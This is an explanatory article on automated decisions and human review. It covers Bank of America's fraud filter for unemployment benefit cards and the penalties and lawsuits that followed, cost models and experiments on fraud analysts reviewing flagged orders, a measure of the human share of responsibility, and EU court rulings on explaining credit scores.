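The bank relied solely on the filter to refuse claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. According to the CFPB, the people it classed as wrongly refused had made about 188,000 claims. The bureau gave no figure for correct refusals, so the filter's overall error rate is unknown.

Cardholders with frozen accounts went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments or ran up late fees and interest on other accounts. The CFPB listed foreclosure, eviction and car repossession among the effects.

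Lindsay McClure, one of the cardholders who later sued, described filing a fraud claim that the old checks might have settled quickly. On 30 November 2020 she received a text alert about a $1,003 withdrawal in Los Angeles while she was in El Cajon, about 127 miles away. She reported it the next morning and pointed out the distance. A representative told her that a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days, but the bank's letter refusing her claim was dated the next day. The bank refunded her in late January, just after she sued, but her account stayed frozen for another two weeks, so she could not reach the money.

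Candace Koole discovered the theft when a shop declined her card and she had to leave her groceries behind. Someone had withdrawn $8,760 over nine days. The bank refused her claim within one business day and froze her account for 77 days. She got the money back in April 2021, again shortly after a court filing in her case. The timing in both cases suggests, but doesn't prove, that litigation prompted a proper review.

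The bank also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid. It reopened cases that Californians had submitted since 1 April 2020 and reversed more than 11,000 permanent refunds. Kuang Ting Chong, for example, had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in July, and on 2 September the bank wrote that its investigation was complete and his refund was permanent. On 4 October it took the $1,000 back. This left his account with a negative balance, so his next benefit payments went towards the debt.

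In these cases the bank preferred the filter's result to the conclusion of its earlier investigation, which had considered more evidence. This resembles automation bias, except that the preference was part of the bank's procedure and did not depend on an individual reviewer trusting the filter.

### How cardholders could get their accounts back

The bank's refusal letters said cardholders could phone or write to have a claim reopened. But the letters to Californians did not mention that the bank had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020, the bank sent a separate letter about the freeze several days after imposing it, and some cardholders never received one.

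Between September and December 2020, callers to the division that accepted claims waited over an hour on average. Some agents told cardholders that the state had frozen their accounts, when the bank had done so.

To unfreeze an account, a Californian generally had to prove their identity again through the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency responsible for the benefits. In July 2020, EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or almost 4,800 each. In August, it answered and resolved only 1% of incoming calls.

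The bank told the court that EDD was better placed to confirm people's identities, which was plausible in principle because EDD had assessed their applications. But the bank had met EDD dozens of times over the summer, and the CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the agency could not handle the extra work quickly. The bank had not told EDD about the filter or the freezes before introducing them.

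An identity check could confirm that the benefits belonged to the cardholder but couldn't establish who had made the withdrawal, so it couldn't settle the whole dispute.

Until 18 March 2021 the bank made only one exception to the EDD requirement. It restored access without EDD when a cardholder complained of particular hardship through a state or congressional representative, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media, and the complaint reached the bank's executives.

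### The duty to investigate under Regulation E

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, govern these disputes. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank must investigate, determine whether an error occurred and report the result within ten business days. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds the customer within those ten business days. The limit is 90 days for some kinds of payment, but not for cash machine withdrawals.

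A bank that finds no error must explain its findings within three business days of finishing the investigation. It also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer, or that the conditions for making the customer pay for an unauthorised one are met. (A separate rule, important for shopping agents, covers customers who give their card or login details to someone else.)

The regulation requires the bank to conduct a reasonable investigation, which must at least include a review of its own records about the alleged error. The CFPB read the Act to mean that a bank cannot reject a claim unless it has investigated in good faith and has a reasonable basis for believing that the account was not in error.

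The CFPB objected that Bank of America considered no relevant information beyond the filter's result. The bank could say that running a claim through the filter was a kind of investigation, but the objection is convincing for cash machine claims, which met the first indicator because of their transaction type. Meeting that indicator did not show whether McClure, for example, had authorised a withdrawal 127 miles away. In practice, the bank had also shifted the burden of proof, since cardholders had to come back with evidence before anyone would examine their claims.

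This reasoning does not require a person to investigate every claim. A program that compared locations and past spending and considered the cardholder's report might satisfy Regulation E, although the CFPB did not have to decide that. Its order is stricter for this bank's unemployment cards and bars the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account solely on the results of an automated fraud filter, however accurate the filter is.

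The CFPB also found the refusals and freezes in California "unfair" under consumer protection law because they caused substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. The order covers the last point in one sentence and does not estimate how much fraud the filter prevented. The CFPB considered reversing the refunds "abusive" because it took unreasonable advantage of customers who had no control over how or when the bank investigated their claims.

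### What the bank faced and what people decided

The bank was responding to a surge in fraud. When the CFPB announced the penalty, it acknowledged that thieves were stealing from legitimate cardholders, while other criminals obtained benefits and then filed false claims for more money. A bank declaration in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California cited the state auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021. The bank argued that no fraud strategy can catch only criminals, so it had to balance protecting legitimate customers against stopping fraud. In a later filing, quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, it described the episode as "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history".

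The bank struggled to tell theft victims from fraudsters who had withdrawn the money themselves, because both could report the same thing. But even if most claims were false, the bank needed some way to find the honest ones, and its earlier checks could have helped.

In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which the volume of claims made "unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that, before introducing the filter, the bank knew or should have known that it would wrongly refuse some claims. No employee decided to refuse McClure's claim, but people at the bank adopted a rule that was certain to refuse some claims like hers.

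The volume of claims is a weaker excuse for reversing old refunds. The bank had already investigated the claims behind them, so leaving the refunds in place would have taken no more work. People still chose to apply the new rule to those old claims.

People at the bank also chose how accounts could be unfrozen. From March 2021 the bank let cardholders prove their identity to it directly. It could have offered this from the start, although that would have required staff. Fewer than 300 agents were taking claims from unemployment cardholders nationwide through September 2020, so the bank had automated the freezing of accounts without providing enough people to correct mistakes.

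The order doesn't name the individuals who made these choices. It imposes the penalty on the bank and makes the board ultimately responsible for compliance. In the private litigation, the bank tried and failed to stop lawyers from questioning its executives, according to Law360's *BofA Still Can't Block Exec Depositions In COVID Fraud MDL*. The bank later argued that the testimony of top executives confirmed there was no evidence to justify punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

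The cardholders also argue that the bank made the thefts possible by issuing cards with a magnetic stripe but no chip. The bank replies that its contract with California required it only to meet a standard for magnetic stripe cards, and that it had no legal duty to include chips. If the cardholders are right, the bank first exposed them to a common type of fraud and then automatically refused their claims about it.

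### Penalties, repayment and lawsuits up to 2026

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restricted the bank's use of the filter more than a year before the regulators announced their penalties. Its *Preliminary Injunction* (2021), dated 1 June, prohibited the bank from using the filter's results to resolve Californians' claims or freeze their accounts. The bank had to reopen and investigate claims that it had refused solely because of the filter, and accept proof of identity at its branches. It also had to staff its phone lines to keep the average wait to five minutes or less, 90% of the time. The bank and the cardholders had worked out the wording with a magistrate judge's help.

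The automatic reopening of claims under the injunction did not cover those the bank had "previously paid". That wording may explain why many reversed refunds remained uncorrected. According to the CFPB, until at least December 2021 the bank restored those refunds only when a cardholder asked for reconsideration.

On 14 July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million the same day (OCC, 2022). According to Orrick's *CFPB, OCC issue consent orders against national bank* (2022), the OCC found, among other things, that the bank had failed to establish effective risk management for the card programme.

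The CFPB also ordered redress for cardholders nationwide, which it expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank had to repay the amounts it had wrongly refused and add a lump sum for the harm of losing access to the account. Cardholders with larger losses could seek more by submitting evidence to an independent administrator. The order excluded some people, including those whom a state found should never have qualified for benefits.

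The bank told the court in 2026 that it had "fully compensated" all members of the California lawsuit for their claim amounts, American Banker reported. This is the bank's own account. Repaying a stolen $1,000 also does not by itself make up for an eviction or a repossessed car. The cardholders want damages of three times their actual losses under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The bank argues that after repayment they can no longer prove any actual damages.

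The private lawsuits, which began in November 2020, ended up before one federal judge in San Diego. In June 2025 he allowed them to proceed as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The five classes cover refused claims, reversed refunds, frozen accounts, poor customer service and the lack of chips. An appeals court refused to hear the bank's challenge (*9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action*, Daily Journal, 2025). *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes* (Perera, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank asked the judge to break up several of the classes, citing new evidence of benefits fraud.

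That same month the OCC ended its order against the bank, according to *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026). The CFPB's separate order was due to last until at least July 2027, and the agency's case page, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), lists no early termination. EDD had already moved California's benefit cards from the bank to another provider in February 2024.

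In August 2026 the judge rejected most of the bank's request to decide the California case without a trial. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that the claims of more than 100,000 people can proceed, including those for treble and punitive damages. The ruling did not find the bank liable. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), from the cardholders' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon, says the judge found "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the first indicator, understaffed its claims call centre and delayed issuing cards with chips.

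## Screening online orders for card fraud

Bank of America's filter rejected claims without anyone checking the results. Many online shops instead have a person review doubtful orders. The value of this review depends on how many honest orders the software flags, how well the reviewer can tell them from fraudulent ones, and how much each mistake costs.

### How an order reaches an analyst

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large, unnamed online retailer screened orders in autumn 2019. A random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, gave each order a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approved every order that scored below 500 (82.1% of orders) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the orders in between, plus some others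 that the retailer's own rules picked out.

An analyst could see the items, the billing and delivery addresses, the location of the customer's internet connection and the history of the card or account. The analyst then approved the order, declined it or escalated it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. Escalation was much more likely to produce the right answer, but it took far longer.

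This arrangement needs two thresholds, and people set both. The number of available staff can matter as much as the risk of fraud when they choose them. *PixSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of fraud in instant payments, tuned its alert threshold to keep five analysts busy. Managers also influence decisions about orders that fall between the thresholds. Analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues said that managers often told them what to aim for, and that the expected speed of review could change around Black Friday.

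### What each mistake costs, and who pays

When a fraudulent order goes through, the cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back. The shop loses the goods and must also pay a surcharge to the card processors. If fraud happens often, the processors may impose penalties, and thieves may learn that the shop is an easy target. After talking to the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the shop's total cost at three times the value of the order.

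A shop that declines an honest order may lose the sale and, later, the customer. The study assumed that half of these customers would give up on the purchase and that one in ten would take away future business worth three times the order. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the order's value. The one-half figure is a guess, because the retailer's data could not show how many declined customers gave up.

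If p is the probability that an order is fraudulent, then on average approving it costs 3p times its value and refusing it costs 0.8(1 − p) times its value. Refusing is therefore cheaper only when p is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. A shop with these costs and no way to investigate should approve an order that has a one-in-six chance of being fraudulent.

This calculation covers only the shop's interests. It leaves out the card issuer, which has to handle the dispute and may bear some of the loss if it cannot recover the money from the shop. Honest customers count only as a source of revenue. A refused customer who pays with another card and keeps shopping there costs the shop nothing under this formula, even if the refusal embarrassed them or, as in Mr A's case, forced them to borrow from a relative.

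### 100,000 orders

Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders of £80 each, and 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent orders, which is 160, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,800 honest ones, which is 998. Only about 14% of the 1,158 flagged orders are fraudulent. Most flags are false positives, despite the low error rate on honest orders, because honest orders outnumber fraudulent ones by 499 to one.

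Suppose analysts review every flagged order and correctly judge 90% of the frauds and 90% of the honest orders. They stop 144 of the 160 frauds and approve the other 16. They approve about 898 of the 998 honest orders and refuse the other 100 or so. The table compares this with two policies that need no analysts, using the costs from Amarasinghe and colleagues.

| | Approve every order | Refuse every flagged order | Review flagged orders |
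|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders that go through | 200 | 40 | 56 |
| Honest orders refused | 0 | 998 | 100 |
| Cost of mistakes to the shop | £48,000 | £73,500 | £19,800 |

Refusing every flagged order would cost the shop more than having no fraud screening. The average flagged order has a 14% chance of being fraudulent, below the 21% at which refusing an order starts to save money. Having analysts review the flagged orders makes the model worth using, although they let through 16 frauds that it flagged and never see the 40 that it missed.

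In the 2022 experiment, analysts who could see the model's score took an average of 51 seconds to review an order. At that rate, reviewing 1,158 orders would take about 16 and a half hours. *PixSim* assumes a median of six minutes for an instant payment, though its developers note that they had no public source for the figure. At six minutes each, the work would take about 116 hours. Even at £50 an hour, it would cost £5,800, well below the £28,000 that review saves compared with approving every order. Review also delays the 898 honest customers whose orders are held and then released.

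The assumption that analysts are 90% accurate is generous. In the same experiment, analysts with the score caught only 49% of the frauds they reviewed and wrongly declined 12% of the honest orders. At those rates, the analysts would stop 79 frauds, and the shop's mistakes would cost about £36,700. Review would still be the cheapest of the three policies, but it would save £11,300 rather than £28,000, before wages.

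The best threshold for the shop may not be the best one for cardholders. Suppose managers lower it so that the model catches 90% of fraud but wrongly flags 3% of good orders. With analysts who are 90% accurate, the shop would stop 18 more frauds but refuse orders from about 200 more honest customers. Its costs would rise by about £8,500, and the analysts would have nearly three times as many orders to review. A shop that considered only its own costs would keep the higher threshold, leaving 18 more cardholders to dispute a charge.

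### Two experiments with the same three analysts

The 2022 experiment was a corrected version of one that Jesus, Bento and colleagues reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, worked on both. The same three professional analysts reviewed real past orders from the retailer's review band, so the researchers knew which orders were fraudulent.

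The analysts first saw only the details of each order. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they also saw an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six facts that had influenced the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. Three widely used methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced these lists.

Jesus and colleagues used 200 orders in each of the first two stages and 300 for each explanation method. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 orders in every condition and added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed facts chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

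| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| With LIME explanation | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 |
| With SHAP explanation | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 |
| With random explanation | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 |
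| With irrelevant explanation | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The mix of orders may explain the difference. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, so 51% accuracy was about what guessing would achieve. In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual fraud rate in the review band, 15%, which the analysts were used to. The 2022 result is therefore the better guide to how the score would affect a working fraud team.

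Accuracy is still a poor measure at that rate, because anyone who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The 2022 study therefore also measured how much possible revenue the analysts' mistakes lost. They lost 9.5% with order details only and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving everything would have lost about 13% if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value. By this measure, the analysts were useful, but the score did not clearly improve their decisions.

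Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. The study assumed that each escalation added ten minutes, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The study also assumed that the senior analyst always reached the right answer.

Analysts were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with the score alone in either experiment. In 2022, SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down, and their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% of the time with the score alone, so asking them whether explanations helped would have misled a manager.

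The explanations would also be an unreliable way to tell a customer why an order was refused. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the facts they listed for the same order. A customer could therefore receive quite different reasons for the same score, depending on which method the shop used.

The analysts also often disagreed with each other. Jesus and colleagues gave all three some of the same orders, about 25 in each of the first two stages. Pairs of analysts agreed on 77% of these when they saw only the order details and on 63% when they had the score, which was no better than chance given how often they approved orders. The sample is small, but it suggests that a customer's result can depend on who reviews the order.

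Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, even though they were all the analysts available for this work. The stages always came in the same sequence, so practice may account for some of the changes. Both studies used a looser threshold for statistical significance than the usual 5%. The orders date from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how analysts would work with current AI tools.

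### Newer studies of people reviewing alerts

Newer experiments in neighbouring fields have had better results. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool that guides people who investigate possible computer intrusions. Participants were faster and more accurate when the tool pointed them to the most relevant features of an alert, with 86.5% accuracy compared with 65.4% without it. They also judged 54% of false positives correctly with the guidance and none without it. But another version of the tool, which participants described as showing both the full set of features and the relevant ones, did not raise accuracy. The experiment was also small, apparently with only 13 participants, judging by its percentages.

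*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that supplied citations to people checking whether a case met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter.

Reviewers can check a citation. In their 2022 interviews, the fraud analysts also wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the order. Being able to check the explanation may be why the court assistant helped and the lists of six facts did not. The tasks are too different to be sure, because a missing document can settle whether a legal requirement is met, while no single fact about an order usually proves fraud.

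Another problem is that language models can write convincing reasons that have no basis in the data. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) calls for studies that test whether fraud reviewers notice fabricated reasons. It also calls for research on whether appeals reverse wrong decisions and whether customers find the process fair.

### Learning which orders to pass to a person

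A review band sends an order to a person when the model's prediction is uncertain, regardless of whether the person is likely to do better. Punzi and colleagues distinguish two ways for a system to learn when to hand over a case. In "learning to reject", the system incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and R for passing on a case, the system should pass on a case whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than R. In "learning to defer", the system also estimates how well the person would judge that case.

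The £80 orders show why this matters. Approving an order costs £240p on average and refusing it costs £64(1 − p). Suppose a review costs £1 in staff time and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The expected cost of a review is then:

1 + 0.1 × [240p + 64(1 − p)]

This is lower than the cost of either automatic decision when p is between about 3% and 69%, so the shop should send those orders to the reviewer. If the reviewer instead performs like the analysts who saw the score in 2022, the range shrinks to between about 7% and 31%. A shop that sets its thresholds without measuring its reviewers' accuracy may be sending them many orders that it would do better to decide automatically. (The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally good across the whole range, which is unlikely.)

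Real fraud teams have several analysts with different strengths and limited time. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a system for this situation that learns from past reviews how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given kind of case. It then distributes the whole batch of cases to minimise the total cost of errors without giving anyone too much work. Earlier methods typically needed every analyst's opinion on every past case, but this one needs only one opinion per case, which is closer to the records a fraud team would have. In tests, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

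But the nine analysts in each test team were synthetic, meaning that software generated their decisions. Real data is scarce, and *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides decisions by 50 synthetic analysts because no public data set of this kind existed for fraud detection. Synthetic analysts can have varied biases, but they need not behave like people, who get tired, learn from feedback or lose trust in the system. The 8.4% saving is therefore a reason to try the method with a real team, but it does not show that the method would work there.

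Such a system would also add another automated decision, the choice of analyst. If that choice affected whether an honest order went through, the customer would have no way of knowing.

### Measuring the human share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine's help:

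Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about the person's choice and equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the proportion of choices that are option x. It is zero if the choice is always the same and, with two options, greatest when both are equally common. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The human share is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the person's choices are unrelated to the machine's classifications.

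In the worked example, let X be whether an order is finally refused and Y whether the model flagged it. Orders that nobody reviews are approved automatically, so their value of X is "not refused". Including them goes slightly beyond Douer and Meyer's experiments, in which a person made a choice in every case.

1. The shop refuses 244 of the 100,000 orders, which gives H(X) = 0.0247 bits.
2. An unflagged order always goes through, so no uncertainty remains about it. Analysts refuse 21% of flagged orders, which leaves 0.743 bits of uncertainty for each. Flagged orders are 1.158% of the total, so H(X|Y) = 0.01158 × 0.743 = 0.0086 bits.
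3. The human share is 0.0086 / 0.0247, or about 35%.

The human share depends heavily on which orders are counted. Among the flagged orders alone, Y is always the same and gives no information about the outcome, so the human share is 100%, even though the analysts do the same work as when all orders are counted. A shop that wanted to prove that people control its decisions could quote the 100% figure, while a customer whose order was refused might point out that the analysts never looked at almost 99% of orders.

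A high share also doesn't mean the person is doing a good job. If the analysts tossed a coin for each flagged order, their share of all decisions would still be about 23%. The formula counts any departure from the machine's classification as a human contribution, including random mistakes.

### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the formula on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. Defective products tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good products. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the product as defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

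Every student worked with two versions of the machine, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time. The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped, so that one group of students could judge the products about as well as the weaker machine and the other about as well as the stronger one. They then compared the theoretical share, the measured share and felt responsibility. The theoretical share is what the formula gives for a person who makes the best possible use of the machine, and the measured share comes from what the students did. Felt responsibility is the students' rating of their contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

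| Student | Machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The gap was largest when weaker students worked with the stronger machine. They should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, because they overestimated their own judgement. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that a person can make a decision worse by taking a larger part in it.

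Once Douer and Meyer had put the students' ratings of how responsible they felt on the same scale as the measured shares, the ratings closely followed those shares. The weaker students felt more responsible than the theory would justify, and they were right to, because they had interfered more. The ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed.

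A second experiment, with 30 students, compared two machines with different thresholds. Both machines were good at telling the products apart and all of the students were weak at it, but one machine gave a red light so readily that only about half of the products it marked were defective. The theoretical human share rose from 12% with the ordinary threshold to 73% with the oversensitive one, the measured share from 43% to 85%, and felt responsibility from 2.3 to 4.2. Managers of a fraud team can also change how much of the decision falls to the analysts just by moving a threshold.

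The formula doesn't count those managers separately. It divides each decision between the reviewer and the machine, so it attributes the effects of the suspicion threshold to the machine. In the worked example, the machine's 65% includes choices by the people who built the model and set the threshold. The reviewer's 35% describes a causal contribution and doesn't establish whether anyone was careless or who should pay.

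The formula also assumes that the reviewer's behaviour stays the same over time, so learning and fatigue can distort the result. Because it averages over many decisions, it can't show who was responsible for one refused order. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses this second problem. It begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and whose chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer argue that whether anyone deserves blame for ignoring a warning depends partly on how often such warnings are false.

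Two measures have been suggested for a single event. The first compares the person's final estimate of the situation with two others, one based only on the machine's information and one based only on the person's own. The closer the final estimate is to the machine's, the smaller the human contribution. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available option, and gives a result between 0 and 1.

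The measure of reasonableness could help an analyst who has to defend a decision, but it depends on the scale used for benefits. Suppose an analyst refuses a typical flagged order from the worked example without learning anything more about it. The expected cost is £55, compared with £33 for approving it. The refusal scores 0.80, which is fairly reasonable, if costs are in hundreds of pounds, but practically zero if they are in pounds. Anyone who used the measure in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the choice of scale.

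## A mobile phone contract refused because of a credit score

Credit checks often divide the work between separate companies, whereas an online shop that screens orders for fraud usually chooses its own thresholds and employs its own reviewers. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because another company's software had assessed her as a poor credit risk, and she spent years trying to find out why.

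The court papers call the woman in this case CK. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what a company must explain about an automated decision.

### One company's score and another's refusal

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), then called Bisnode, sells credit assessments. It held the data about CK and calculated her score, and the phone company used the result.

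| | What it had | What it did | What it told CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&B | Personal data such as her date of birth, address and sex, and the formula for the score | Assessed her creditworthiness automatically | A score that suggested very good credit, and a statement that it had given certain data "equal weighting" |
| Phone company | D&B's assessment | Refused to make or extend the contract | That she was not creditworthy enough |

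D&B's information made CK look like an excellent customer, yet the assessment behind the refusal apparently found that she could not afford €10 a month. The judgment doesn't record what score the phone company required, or whether any of its employees considered her application.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the law by failing to explain the assessment, or at least to give adequate reasons why it could not.

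That decision became final, but D&B gave CK no more information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought D&B had already done enough. CK went back to court. The judge appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose, then asked the CJEU how to interpret the law. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce. It left the Vienna court to decide what D&B had to tell her.

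### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

CK's rights came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects.

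The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

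These rules are simplest to apply when one company makes the decision and knows how its software reached it. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a lender that refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from a separate company, the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, it gave her the score and a general description of its methods. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

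The CJEU did not accept that only SCHUFA's clients were making decisions. It reasoned that "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. It also had a significant effect on people, since the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

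The CJEU was also worried about what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could ask the lender to explain the score, but lenders generally don't have that information. SCHUFA has it but wouldn't have to explain the score to her, because legally it would have made no decision. Its scoring would also avoid Article 22's other restrictions. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, likewise notes in its summary of the case that SCHUFA was better placed than the lender to explain the score.

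The judgment did not ban credit scoring, but an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions. The German court doubted that Germany's law on credit scoring was enough, because it regulated how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

### The objection that a credit agency only supplies a number

SCHUFA's argument still has some force. An agency doesn't choose how its clients use a score. One bank might refuse everyone below a fixed threshold, while another treats the score as a minor consideration. Under the judgment, calculating the same score counts as an automated decision when the agency sends it to the first bank but not the second. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on its clients' behaviour, which it may not be able to observe.

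Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, considers it less clear that a score can count as a decision. It notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. An agency might get a different result if it could show that its clients give real weight to other facts.

But agencies sell scores to companies that want to make this kind of decision. The agencies can ask clients how they use the scores, or set conditions in their contracts. An agency's model also determines which customers fall below a client's threshold. It is reasonable to make the agency explain that part of the outcome, since nobody else can.

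The judgment does less to help customers change the outcome. If D&B made the decision about CK, the person who has to reconsider it works for D&B. That person can correct a record and recalculate the score but cannot make the phone company offer a contract. The phone company's staff could offer one even if they couldn't explain the score. A customer may therefore need both companies to act, unless the phone company accepts the corrected score automatically.

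### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled in CK's case that a customer can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell which of her personal data the software used. Its purpose is to help people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

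A formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step in the calculation. Suppose an agency calculates scores like this:

S = 500 − 2a − 3b

If a customer's values are a = 14 and b = 20, her score is 412. She can check the arithmetic, but she can't tell whether the agency has made a mistake about her. She would need to know, for example, that a depends on how long she has lived at her address, that everyone who moved in the last year gets 14, and that b comes from a record of an unpaid bill.

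The expert in CK's case said D&B should disclose the formula and also the personal data that went into it, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Before the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) gave an independent opinion advising the judges to require more detail. He wanted companies to describe their criteria and the weight of each, with enough context for the customer to check that the result follows from them. The judgment does not mention a general duty to disclose weights, so it is unclear whether companies must always do so.

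### Two specimen explanations

An agency that used the invented formula above might send this reply, which would fail the test:

> We calculated your score with the formula S = 500 − 2a − 3b. The values a and b come from our analysis of your personal data. We cannot give you further details because our method is a trade secret.

The customer can't tell which facts the agency used or how they affected her. This explanation of the same score would probably pass:

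> We gave you a score of 412, and the phone company requires 450 for this contract. Everyone starts with 500 points. We took off 60 because our records show an unpaid bill of €85 from June 2024, and 28 because you have lived at your address for less than a year. We used no other information about you. Without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 472, which is enough. Living at your address for longer would have raised it only to 440 if the bill was still unpaid. If the bill is not yours or you have paid it, you can send us evidence, and an employee will check the record and recalculate your score. You can also tell us if you disagree with the result for any other reason.

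This letter needs to include the phone company's threshold of 450, which the agency might not know. Without the threshold, the customer would learn what had lowered her score but not whether correcting the record would have got her the contract. The CJEU did not say which company should supply it.

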